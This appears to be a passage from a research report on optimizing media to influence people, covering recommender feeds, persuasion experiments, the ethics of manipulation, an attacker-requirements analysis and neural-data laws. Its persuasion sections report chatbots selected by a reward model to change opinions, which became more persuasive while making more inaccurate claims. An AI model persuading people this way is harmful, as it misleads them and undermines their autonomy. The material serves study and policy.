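*GazeFusion* (2024) generates pictures from a written description and a map of where viewers should look. In eye-tracking tests, its pictures directed people's gaze to the intended areas better than those from two other methods. The researchers also generated videos but checked them only with other saliency models, so the videos' effect on viewers is a prediction.

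These edits have a more direct effect than most brain-guided images, because the designer wants people to look at a particular spot and can check whether they do. But people can look at a logo without wanting the product.

### Feeds that select for watch time

Recommender systems usually leave the content alone and choose which items each person sees. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes the system behind one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. For each user $u$ and video $v$, it predicts several actions $\hat{y}_k$, including how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share the video. It then combines the predictions into a score:

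$$\text{score}(u,v)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat{y}_k(u,v)$$

The company sets the weights $w_k$ according to its business goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone would probably watch video A for 20 seconds and video B for 35, and has a 5 per cent chance of liking A and a 1 per cent chance of liking B. If a second counts for 1 point and a like for 200, A scores 30 and B scores 37. If a like counts for 400 instead, A scores 40 and B scores 39, so A ranks higher.

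This is a closed loop that uses the user's behaviour instead of a brain recording. The app shows one video at a time and repeats it until the user swipes, so it can measure how long they watch each one even if they never press a button. In the MindPilot experiment, by contrast, people had to rate every picture.

It is harder to say how much extra time this takes from people. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) cites a report that watch time on YouTube rose by 50 per cent a year for three years after the company began considering how much of each video people watched, but YouTube might have grown quickly anyway. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), people who shared their TikTok histories had roughly doubled their daily time on the app after 80 days. The share of videos they finished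 stayed about the same. They were watching more videos, which could reflect a growing habit as much as better recommendations.

Randomized experiments are more convincing. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes one on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. When researchers moved consenting users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first, those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. Companies also run their own experiments. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how Netflix kept a small group of subscribers on an older recommendation system while it improved the system for others. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of many changes, some of which might be too small to detect alone.

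Companies can also use the same signals to improve generated videos and advertisements. Suppose that 2 per cent of viewers click on an advertisement and a new version would raise this to 2.2 per cent. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 80,000 viewers per version. If 400 million people each saw one advertisement a day, a platform could run 2,500 such comparisons daily. An image generator could supply the versions, much as AI models repeatedly revised the product photographs in *Visual Persuasion*. However, the process improves only what the company measures, so a misleading picture that people click on and then regret would count as a success.

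### Personalized videos in the scanner

*A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* summarizes a 2021 experiment in which Su, Zhou and colleagues scanned 30 TikTok users as they watched videos they had not seen before. Some were recommendations from the person's own account, and others were videos TikTok shows new users. The personalized videos produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, which is linked to inward thought. Activity in these parts also followed activity in the primary visual and auditory areas more closely.

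TikTok had therefore found videos that affected this network differently, without using any brain data. But people probably also enjoyed those videos more. In *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior*, which used a similar design, 91 per cent of participants preferred the clips from their own account. Neither experiment included videos that people had picked themselves, so neither can show whether a recommender affects the brain differently from other sources of videos people like.

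A lasting effect on the brain would be a greater concern. According to *Association between usage intensity of short video platforms and altered brain function*, more than 800 million people in China used short-video platforms by 2020, for around two hours a day on average. The study compares resting brain activity in heavier and lighter users. A difference between the two groups could mean that the videos changed people's brains, or that people whose brains already differed were drawn to the videos.

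### Facebook's experiment on emotion

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. The experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), tested whether friends' emotional posts affect how people feel. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. The share of these posts removed ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

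Software then counted the emotional words in what these people wrote:

| Posts removed from the feed | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10 fewer per 10,000 words | 4 more per 10,000 words |
| Negative | 6 more per 10,000 words | 7 fewer per 10,000 words |

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, about a fiftieth of the effect of ordinary films and music on mood in experiments. However, those experiments measure mood with ratings instead of words.

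The words people post are also an uncertain guide to their feelings. Someone whose friends seem gloomy might keep good news to themselves without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues reply that mimicry alone can't explain the results, because users who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words as well as fewer positive ones. But tact might explain both changes, and nobody asked the users how they felt.

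The experiment became notorious because Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

### Reordering hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) asked consenting participants directly about their feelings. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people on X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them.

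An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the details. After three days without changes, one group spent a week with the flagged posts pushed far down the feed, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91 per cent. Another group saw about 11 extra flagged posts a day, an increase of 23 per cent. Each had its own control group. Participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the opposing party from 0 to 100:

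| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth, while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a change of about 2 points in warmth equals three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. The result is imprecise, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the group with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

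This experiment shows that the order of a feed can change people's feelings, but not that companies order feeds in a way that makes people hostile. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. The earlier version of the paper found no significant effect on time spent on X. The Decoder reports that in the final version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. A company that maximizes engagement might therefore have some reason to keep hostile posts near the top.

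Northwestern University (2026) reports on an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky, in which researchers built several feeds and studied 2,000 politically committed Americans. Ranking posts by engagement exposed people to more contentious political content than showing the newest posts first.

Longer exposure to a different feed does not seem to produce much larger effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives changed what people saw on three platforms at once. According to Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, all five reduced hostility between parties, but only two had statistically significant effects, of about 0.04 standard deviations each. One of these two only added news from varied sources. The alternatives had no detectable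 effect on well-being, and people using them reported more negative experiences on social media.

### A feed that moved political opinions

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the feed that X used in 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological.

Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch did not detectably change which party they supported or how they felt about the other side.

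Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared after it was turned off. This could also explain why the experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, found no political effects.

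The result matters because X's feed shifted opinions in ordinary use, without a researcher picking the posts. But only 24 per cent of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who avoid the default may respond to it differently. The experiment also can't separate the effect of maximizing engagement from that of any other goal X built into its ranking.

### Conversations optimized to persuade

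The most direct feedback on whether an argument changed someone's belief is their stated opinion before and after seeing it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* to test 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Persuasive conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

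The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction:

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\{r_1,\dots,r_{12}\}}\hat{\Delta}(h,r)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in opinion, which takes the place of a neural response.

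| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A version of GPT-4o with newer training by its developer | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, for open-source chatbots | 2.3 |
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Training the chatbot with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
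| Choosing replies with the reward model, for leading developers' chatbots | 0.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

Personalization added no more than 1 point, whether the researchers gave the chatbot a person's initial rating and their explanation of it or trained models on details such as age, gender and party. Brain scans of individual viewers had likewise added little to a model of the group. The experiment used only a few facts about each person, so a company with years of someone's messages might do better.

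The more persuasive chatbots generally made more checkable claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Explicitly telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that lying was not what persuaded people. The researchers estimate that combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate.

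### Chatbots against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders, who could win up to £1,000 if they performed best. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid research.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
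|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It did not significantly improve their results.

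The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held a chatbot to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also changed the pace of the conversation, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims alone explains the advantage. People were poor at noticing false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

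Most of the change in opinion faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when measured 5 to 10 months after the conversation, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely significant (p = 0.043).

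### From opinions to actions

People who change their opinions don't always change their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised signing rates by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

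The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The correlation between the two effects across versions was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, though with only 15 and 8 versions to compare, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. The chatbots also mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the petition, while mainly winning signatures from people who already did.

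Chatbots also raised more money than professionals. In the comparison with experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

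Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are low-stakes actions, and the researchers paid people to take part. Outside an experiment, most people could close the chat.

### How a small shift adds up

Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter on a platform as large as Facebook. To see how, suppose that 10 million people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question. Their support, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. If a campaign reaches $n$ of these people and raises their support by $d$ standard deviations, the number of extra supporters is

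$$n\,\big[\Phi(d)-0.5\big]\approx 0.4\,n\,d$$

where $\Phi(d)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $d$. The approximation works when $d$ is small.

| Campaign | People reached | Shift (standard deviations) | Extra supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation, immediately afterwards | 1 million | 0.52 | 197,000 |
| AI conversation, 5 to 10 months later | 1 million | 0.076 | 30,000 |
| A small change to everyone's feed | 10 million | 0.02 | 80,000 |

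The AI figures use the measured shifts of 12.9 and 1.9 points. The figure for the feed is hypothetical and based on the size of Facebook's effect on emotional words. If the feed kept its effect, then after several months a barely measurable change that reaches everyone would produce more supporters than a persuasive conversation with one person in ten. The 80,000 extra supporters are only 0.8 per cent of the population, but enough to decide a very close vote.

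These totals depend on several generous assumptions. The calculation assumes that everyone would respond like the volunteers in an experiment and that there is no opposing campaign. It also places many people near the midpoint, where a small shift can move them across. If half as many people were near the middle, the two smaller shifts would produce about half as many supporters. People who express support in a survey also may not vote. The AI's long-term effect is itself uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.4 to 3.3 points, which corresponds to about 6,000 to 53,000 extra supporters.

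One omission, that people affect their friends, works in the other direction. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found that rain changed the emotional tone of people's Facebook posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. If opinions spread the same way, a campaign would reach more people than it targeted.

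### Is brain data worth the trouble?

Behavioural methods usually have far more data than brain-guided ones, and the data are closer to what a company or campaign wants:

| Method | Signal | Amount of data | What the signal leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images for chosen brain regions (Gu and colleagues) | Blood oxygen | 8 people scanned 30 to 40 times each to build the model, and 6 to test it | Whether viewers feel or choose anything different |
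| Edits that redirect gaze (*Look here!*) | Where people look | About 50 viewers per image in the test | Whether they like what they see |
| Short-video feed | Watch time, likes and shares | Over 400 million users a day | Whether people are glad they watched |
| Chatbot with a reward model | Stated opinion | 56,283 conversations | Whether people act on the opinion |

Optimizing without brain data also costs far less per person. Piccardi's participants received 20 dollars for ten days, and platforms already record watch time in the normal course of business. Every hour of brain scanning requires a scanner and an operator.

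Small samples are a particular problem for anyone hoping to produce small effects across a large population. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people in each of two groups. Facebook's experiment had about 155,000 in each condition. A team that scans six people can detect a strong response in the face area, but can't tell whether one version of an advertisement shifted opinions slightly more than another.

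Brain data could still be useful where behaviour is missing or misleading. A film studio can't count clicks on a film it hasn't released. This is part of the appeal of scoring videos with TRIBE, although the studio could show the film to a test audience instead. People may also hide their reactions or be unable to describe them.

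## When steering brain responses is manipulation, and what an attack would need

A studio that used predicted brain responses to choose between two trailers would not necessarily be manipulating anyone, because a good argument also changes people's brains and choices. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what else defines it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) groups the main accounts and raises objections to each.

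Three invented cases help to compare the accounts:

- **Charity film:** A charity asks for donations in a film with sad music and close-ups of a hungry child.
- **Invisible edit:** An online shop alters a product photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and people become a little more likely to buy the product.
- **Tuned feed:** A video app estimates viewers' attention from EEG earphones and a smartwatch, then plays whichever clip should keep them watching.

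No experiment has produced an edit like the shop's. Edits that people couldn't notice have only nudged judgements such as which of two pictures looks more like a cat.

### What makes an influence manipulative

On the strictest account, influence is manipulation only if it bypasses reason, producing behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation, as people often imagine subliminal advertising does. This is too narrow because it excludes guilt trips, where the person who gives in has still thought about what to do. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, since that would include graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing well for a job interview.

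Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle says that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it settles on something that matters little to the decision. This definition covers much more than lying, but it excludes nagging, which needn't mislead anyone.

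On a third account, manipulation is pressure, such as nagging, that is too weak to count as coercion. For example, a patient might take a drug mainly because refusing would upset the doctor. Most defenders of this account say only that some manipulation works through pressure.

A fourth account focuses on whether the influence is hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. They count an influence as hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Nagging is again a problem for this account, since its targets know what is happening.

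| Account | Charity film | Invisible edit | Tuned feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, viewers can weigh the appeal | Yes | Partly, since viewers can still decide to stop |
| Trickery | Only if it misleads or evokes more pity than the facts justify | Probably, since nothing about the product supports the new preference | If it holds attention on things that matter little to the viewer |
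| Pressure | Possibly, through guilt | No | Possibly, if it makes stopping hard |
| Hidden influence | No, its purpose is obvious | Yes | Depends on what viewers know |

The invisible edit is the clearest case of manipulation, even though its effect would probably be the smallest. The feed is harder to judge. Someone may have agreed to share sensor data without realizing that a particular clip appeared because they seemed tired. If they had turned the feature on to relax and understood how it worked, the same feed would not be manipulative.

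Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits optimized media especially well. In his view, manipulators don't care whether their method shows people any reason to do what the manipulators want. A search that maximizes predicted brain activity doesn't account for such reasons unless its designer adds them to the score. A company using such a search can be careless in this way even if nobody there chose a particular clip or meant to mislead anyone. The same applies to an editor who picks a headline only for its clicks, so using brain data is not what makes the method manipulative.

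Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. A common view is that it is wrong unless the objection to it doesn't apply or is outweighed. Manipulating a theater audience's emotions may not be wrong at all, and the lives saved may justify tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease.

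Manipulation can also be wrong without harming anyone. If the shop's edit led people to buy more vegetables, it might improve their health, but they would still have reason to object that the shop had interfered with their decision.

### Does it matter that the target is a neuron?

Every picture acts on neurons, even though "controlling neurons" sounds worse than "showing pictures". Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, agree with Christoph Bublitz that the first effect of any intervention, even talk therapy, is a physical process in the brain. A moral objection to optimized images must therefore rest on something other than a change in neural activity.

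The book chapter *Why Means Matter* proposes a legal distinction between indirect interventions, which reach the mind through the senses, and direct ones, such as drugs, which bypass the senses. It argues that the law should prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, but generally permit indirect ones, especially when they are a form of free speech. By this test, the electrical current in Mehrer's monkey experiment was a direct intervention, and every optimized image is an indirect one.

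The chapter's main reason for the distinction is that people have more control over what reaches them through their senses. That is usually true, but flashing light enters through the eyes, and someone with photosensitive epilepsy can't choose not to have a seizure. Someone looking at an invisibly edited photograph could look away but has no reason to. In these cases, the distinction permits influences that people are unable or unlikely to resist.

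The philosopher Thomas Douglas uses a different test. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), he argues for a right against actions that significantly change someone's mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Subliminal images can violate this right, as can loot boxes in computer games, which use conditioning. The invisible edits tested so far seem to work this way too, but a bias of a few percentage points between two nearly identical pictures is hardly a significant change.

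*The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a broader right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which would protect people from all non-rational influence, including advertising that gives them no reasons. The charity film's music might then be objectionable too. This view treats brain-guided and ordinary advertising consistently, but it also condemns much of everyday life.

The more convincing tests of manipulation are whether people can notice an influence and whether they can weigh it against their reasons. Neither depends on whether the designer measured neurons. The fact that people's surroundings always influence them somehow doesn't excuse manipulating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passenger on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into others but still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

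### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about brain-guided media has several steps:

1. **Encoding models are improving.** TRIBE v2 was still becoming more accurate as its developers added data.
2. **Generating stimuli is cheap.** Once someone has a model, a computer can test thousands of images or sentences on it without involving a person.
3. **Companies can collect personal data.** Earphones and watches can record bodily signals during ordinary use, and apps already record behaviour.
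4. **Screens can deliver the results.** Augmented reality glasses could too.
5. **People may not notice.** Some edits are invisible, and viewers can't see why a feed chose a particular video.

Even if all five steps are right, they show only that someone might change people's brain responses without their knowledge. The argument works only if those responses also change what people believe or do, and the evidence for that step is the weakest.

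### The MIT patent application

A US patent application that MIT filed in April 2020 shows how far some researchers hope to take the method. *Software And Methods For Controlling Neural Responses In Deep Brain Regions* (Dicarlo, Bashivan and Kar, 2020) claims a method of controlling a subject's neural activity with a stimulus computed by an artificial neural network. The description covers humans as well as monkeys, and claim 9 covers an image also meant to cause an emotional response.

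A patent claim describes what an applicant wants exclusive rights to, not what anyone has achieved. Despite the title, the main experiments controlled neurons in visual area V4. The amygdala appears only as a "hypothesized" region in an analysis of how well neural activity might predict people's ratings of pictures.

The inventors also tried to change what monkeys and people saw. They wanted to create impressions of objects "far stronger" than natural images can produce, and report partial success. Their method turned random noise into images that seemed as face-like as real faces. It also made many, but not all, photographs of dogs look more dog-like to people.

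The evidence on emotion is weaker. People rated how pleasant 900 images were, and a network's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with ratings it had not been trained on. DiCarlo and colleagues suggest that this could help them find images that produce unusual patterns of activity in the amygdala, perhaps making people feel good but calm, which might be clinically useful. They do not report any synthesized images that changed anyone's feelings.

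The application has some evidence for both sides of the debate. Models that predicted V4 activity better generally gave better control, so control may improve as models improve. But the neurons whose activity rose unintentionally tended to be ones that normally respond much like the target. The inventors also expect that controlling neurons independently will get harder as they target more of them.

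### Warnings about AI and brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands or other outputs, for example to help a paralysed person communicate. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, consider what could happen if a language model interpreted the signals. In one example, an EEG shows that a student's attention is fading, and the model simplifies the task or explains it with a metaphor suited to the student's interests. They worry that such a system might favour short-term engagement or comfort over the effort that learning requires. They also warn of "precision semantic suggestion", which they call a threat to mental integrity.

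Such a system would resemble the tuned feed, except that it could write new material in response to each signal. It could also misread the user. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov point out that an interface may reduce a complex state of mind to a label such as "negative valence", so the language model has to infer the meaning from context. The same signal of frustration might mean that the person needs help, wants to do something else or is physically uncomfortable. A user might then accept a fluent but wrong interpretation of what they felt.

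This is also a reason to doubt that the brain signal would add much power. If the signal shows only that someone is frustrated, most of the personalization has to come from their messages and history, which a company could use without an interface. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not test whether such a system can change anyone's mind.

Bagley and Khoshnan (2025), in *Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics*, call human cognition a "critical attack surface" (a point where an attacker could get at a system) for AI-powered attacks on neurotechnology, and say current methods are poorly equipped to protect it. They propose a mathematical notation that describes a person's mental state as a list of quantities and each remark or event as an operation that changes the list. In principle, researchers could use the notation to estimate how a conversation changes someone,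 but Bagley and Khoshnan leave a full analysis of how to do so for later work. They do not provide evidence that an attack would succeed.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics can accept that images control some neurons and still doubt that this gives anyone much power over people. Nobody appears to have shown that raising a brain response with edited content makes people buy more.

People also respond differently to the same material. An average effect can be enough for a campaign to succeed, but someone trying to control a particular person can't rely on it.

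Repetition may weaken an optimized image's effect. Neurons often respond less to a stimulus they have recently processed, and people get tired of advertisements. A designer could keep producing new images, but would then have less chance to test each one. Finding out whether the effects of optimized images add up or fade would take experiments lasting months.

Free eye movements cause another problem. In the experiments behind the patent application, the researchers stopped a trial if the monkey's gaze moved too far from a dot, and the computed images allowed for only small shifts in gaze. People using a phone look wherever they like, sometimes away from the screen.

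Finally, brain-guided media would have to outperform cheaper methods, such as testing messages on clicks or using a chatbot, to be worth the expense.

These objections apply most strongly to precise, hidden control of an individual. They apply less to a company that wants a small average effect on millions of people and can discard whatever fails.

### How a brain response might limit the effect on choice

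A simple calculation shows how two moderate relationships can produce a weak one. Suppose that a feature of a stimulus, such as how closely it matches a design, correlates at 0.4 with a region's response, and that the response correlates at 0.3 with people's choices. If the stimulus affects choices only through that response, and both relationships are linear, the correlation between stimulus and choice is

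$$r_{\text{stimulus, choice}} = 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$$

That accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in choices. The causal effect is at most 0.12, assuming any hidden common cause inflates the link between response and choice. For example, people who already want a product may both respond more strongly to its advertisement and buy it more often. Raising the response in someone else would not necessarily make them want it.

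A correlation of 0.12 would still matter to a seller. Suppose half of an audience sees an optimized advertisement, the other half sees an ordinary one, and half of all viewers buy the product. The correlation would then mean that 56 per cent of the first group buy it, compared with 44 per cent of the second.

But to reach a correlation of 0.4, the optimized advertisement would have to raise the region's response by about 0.87 standard deviations. The sentences designed to drive the language network raised its response by 0.27 standard deviations. That increase corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, which would reduce the difference in purchases from 12 percentage points to about 4.

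The limit of 0.12 fails in several situations:

- **The stimulus has other routes to the choice.** An advertisement might also work by giving a lower price, whose effect the measured region doesn't reflect. Without the assumption of a single route, correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 are compatible with any correlation between stimulus and choice from about −0.75 to 0.99.
- **The measurement is noisy.** If only half the variation in a scan reflects the region's real response, the true correlations are higher, and their product is 0.24.
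- **People differ in a consistent way.** Suppose the two correlations are 0.8 and 0.6 for half the audience and zero for everyone else. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, but the overall correlation between stimulus and choice is 0.24.
- **The relationship isn't linear.** Flashing light has little effect on most people but can cause seizures in a few, which an average correlation would barely reveal.

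A correlation also doesn't limit how much an extreme stimulus could shift choices. With a correlation of 0.12, a stimulus three standard deviations above average would shift choices by 0.36 standard deviations if the straight-line relationship continued that far. Optimization searches for such extremes, but models are least reliable there.

### What an attack would need

An attacker would need much more than a good encoding model:

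| Requirement | Main difficulty | Who may already have it |
|---|---|---|
| A brain response that affects the intended choice | Most evidence shows only that responses and choices are related | Nobody, for most choices |
| A model that works for the intended audience | Brains differ, and good predictions don't guarantee good control | Research groups, for some brain regions |
| Control over what people see or hear | Resizing and compression may spoil small edits, and people look away | Platforms, publishers and device makers |
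| Feedback on whether it works | Small effects require very large tests | Platforms with many users |
| A way to avoid notice | Stronger edits are easier to see | Anyone whose content people have no reason to question |

An attacker might not need to record the victim's brain during the attack. In the patent application's experiments, up to three weeks passed between recording a monkey's responses to natural images and testing the images designed using those responses. However, the researchers kept only recording sites whose responses stayed stable. A model fitted to other people's brain responses might be enough to target a crowd.

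An outsider who uploads an edited picture has little control over how it appears and may get little feedback. A large platform or a maker of augmented reality glasses is better placed because it controls the display and can compare versions across many users. It can also optimize directly on what those users do, so it has less need for brain responses. A company adding a brain or body signal to an existing recommendation system is therefore a more likely practical risk than a stranger trying to implant a belief with a single image.

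People with brain implants are a possible exception. Some implants record from small groups of neurons, as the electrodes in the monkey experiments did. A company or intruder with access to those recordings and the person's screen would have detailed personal data and a way to test new stimuli, which are two of the hardest things to obtain. They would still need to find brain activity that affects the choice they want to change.

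## Safeguards

A company that wanted to steer people through brain implants or EEG earphones would first need recordings of their brain activity, and laws on neural data restrict how it can collect and use those recordings. Other safeguards apply later, to the attempt to influence someone, the models that guide it, or the screen that delivers it. Lawmakers and engineers designed most of these measures for other problems, and some are poorly suited to optimized media.

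### Consent for brain data

At least six US states have passed laws that give special protection to data measured from the nervous system. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four, and Vermont and Delaware passed theirs in 2026. Some of these laws cover only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while others also cover the nerves that connect it to the rest of the body.

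| State | In force | What counts | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral signals | Only data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral signals | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural data |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral signals | May bind only companies that handle genetic data |
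| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central signals | Leaves out signals such as heart rate |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal it | Exempts most companies with data on fewer than 10,000 residents |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Central signals | Consumers can't sue |

Most of these laws require a company to get consent before it processes the data. Vermont's also requires the processing to be "reasonably necessary" for the purpose for which the company collected the data. According to *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, companies that planned to use customers' neural responses to optimize other firms' content will have to reconsider. The rule would therefore make it harder for a video app to tune its feed with EEG data bought from a meditation company. The rule's effect is less clear if the meditation company names advertising as one of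 its purposes from the start.

Small firms bear part of the cost, because Vermont's law has no minimum revenue and applies to any company that processes neural data from 3,000 residents in a year. Enforcement is fairly gentle, since only the attorney general can bring a case and, until mid-2029, must first give the company 60 days to fix any fixable problem. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) found that most of the year's other state bills also rely on attorneys general, although two in Illinois would let individuals sue.

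It is too early to know whether these laws change what companies do, and some may cover very little. Victory points out that hardly anyone uses neural data for identification, which is the only use Colorado's law covers. Montana seems to have copied its definition of a regulated company from an older law on genetic testing, perhaps by accident.

A more basic criticism is that companies can learn much the same things without measuring neurons. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because other data also reveal mental activity. Montana's law, for example, excludes pupil dilation and breathing rate, which can indicate stress or arousal. *Beyond neural data* proposes protecting "cognitive biometrics" instead, which include data from fitness wearables and virtual reality headsets when those data reveal mental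 states. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that legal scholars doubt whether any list of sensitive data can work when companies can draw inferences from almost anything.

A broader definition that covered every trace of nervous activity might include every keystroke, because typing involves signals from the brain to the hands. Lawmakers can avoid this by regulating particular inferences or uses. Delaware's new law treats an inference from ordinary data as sensitive when a company uses it "to reveal or identify" a protected category, according to the Governor of Delaware's *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* (2026). California took a similar approach in September 2026 with a law restricting workplace AI surveillance that infers emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

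### Models that never scan the viewer

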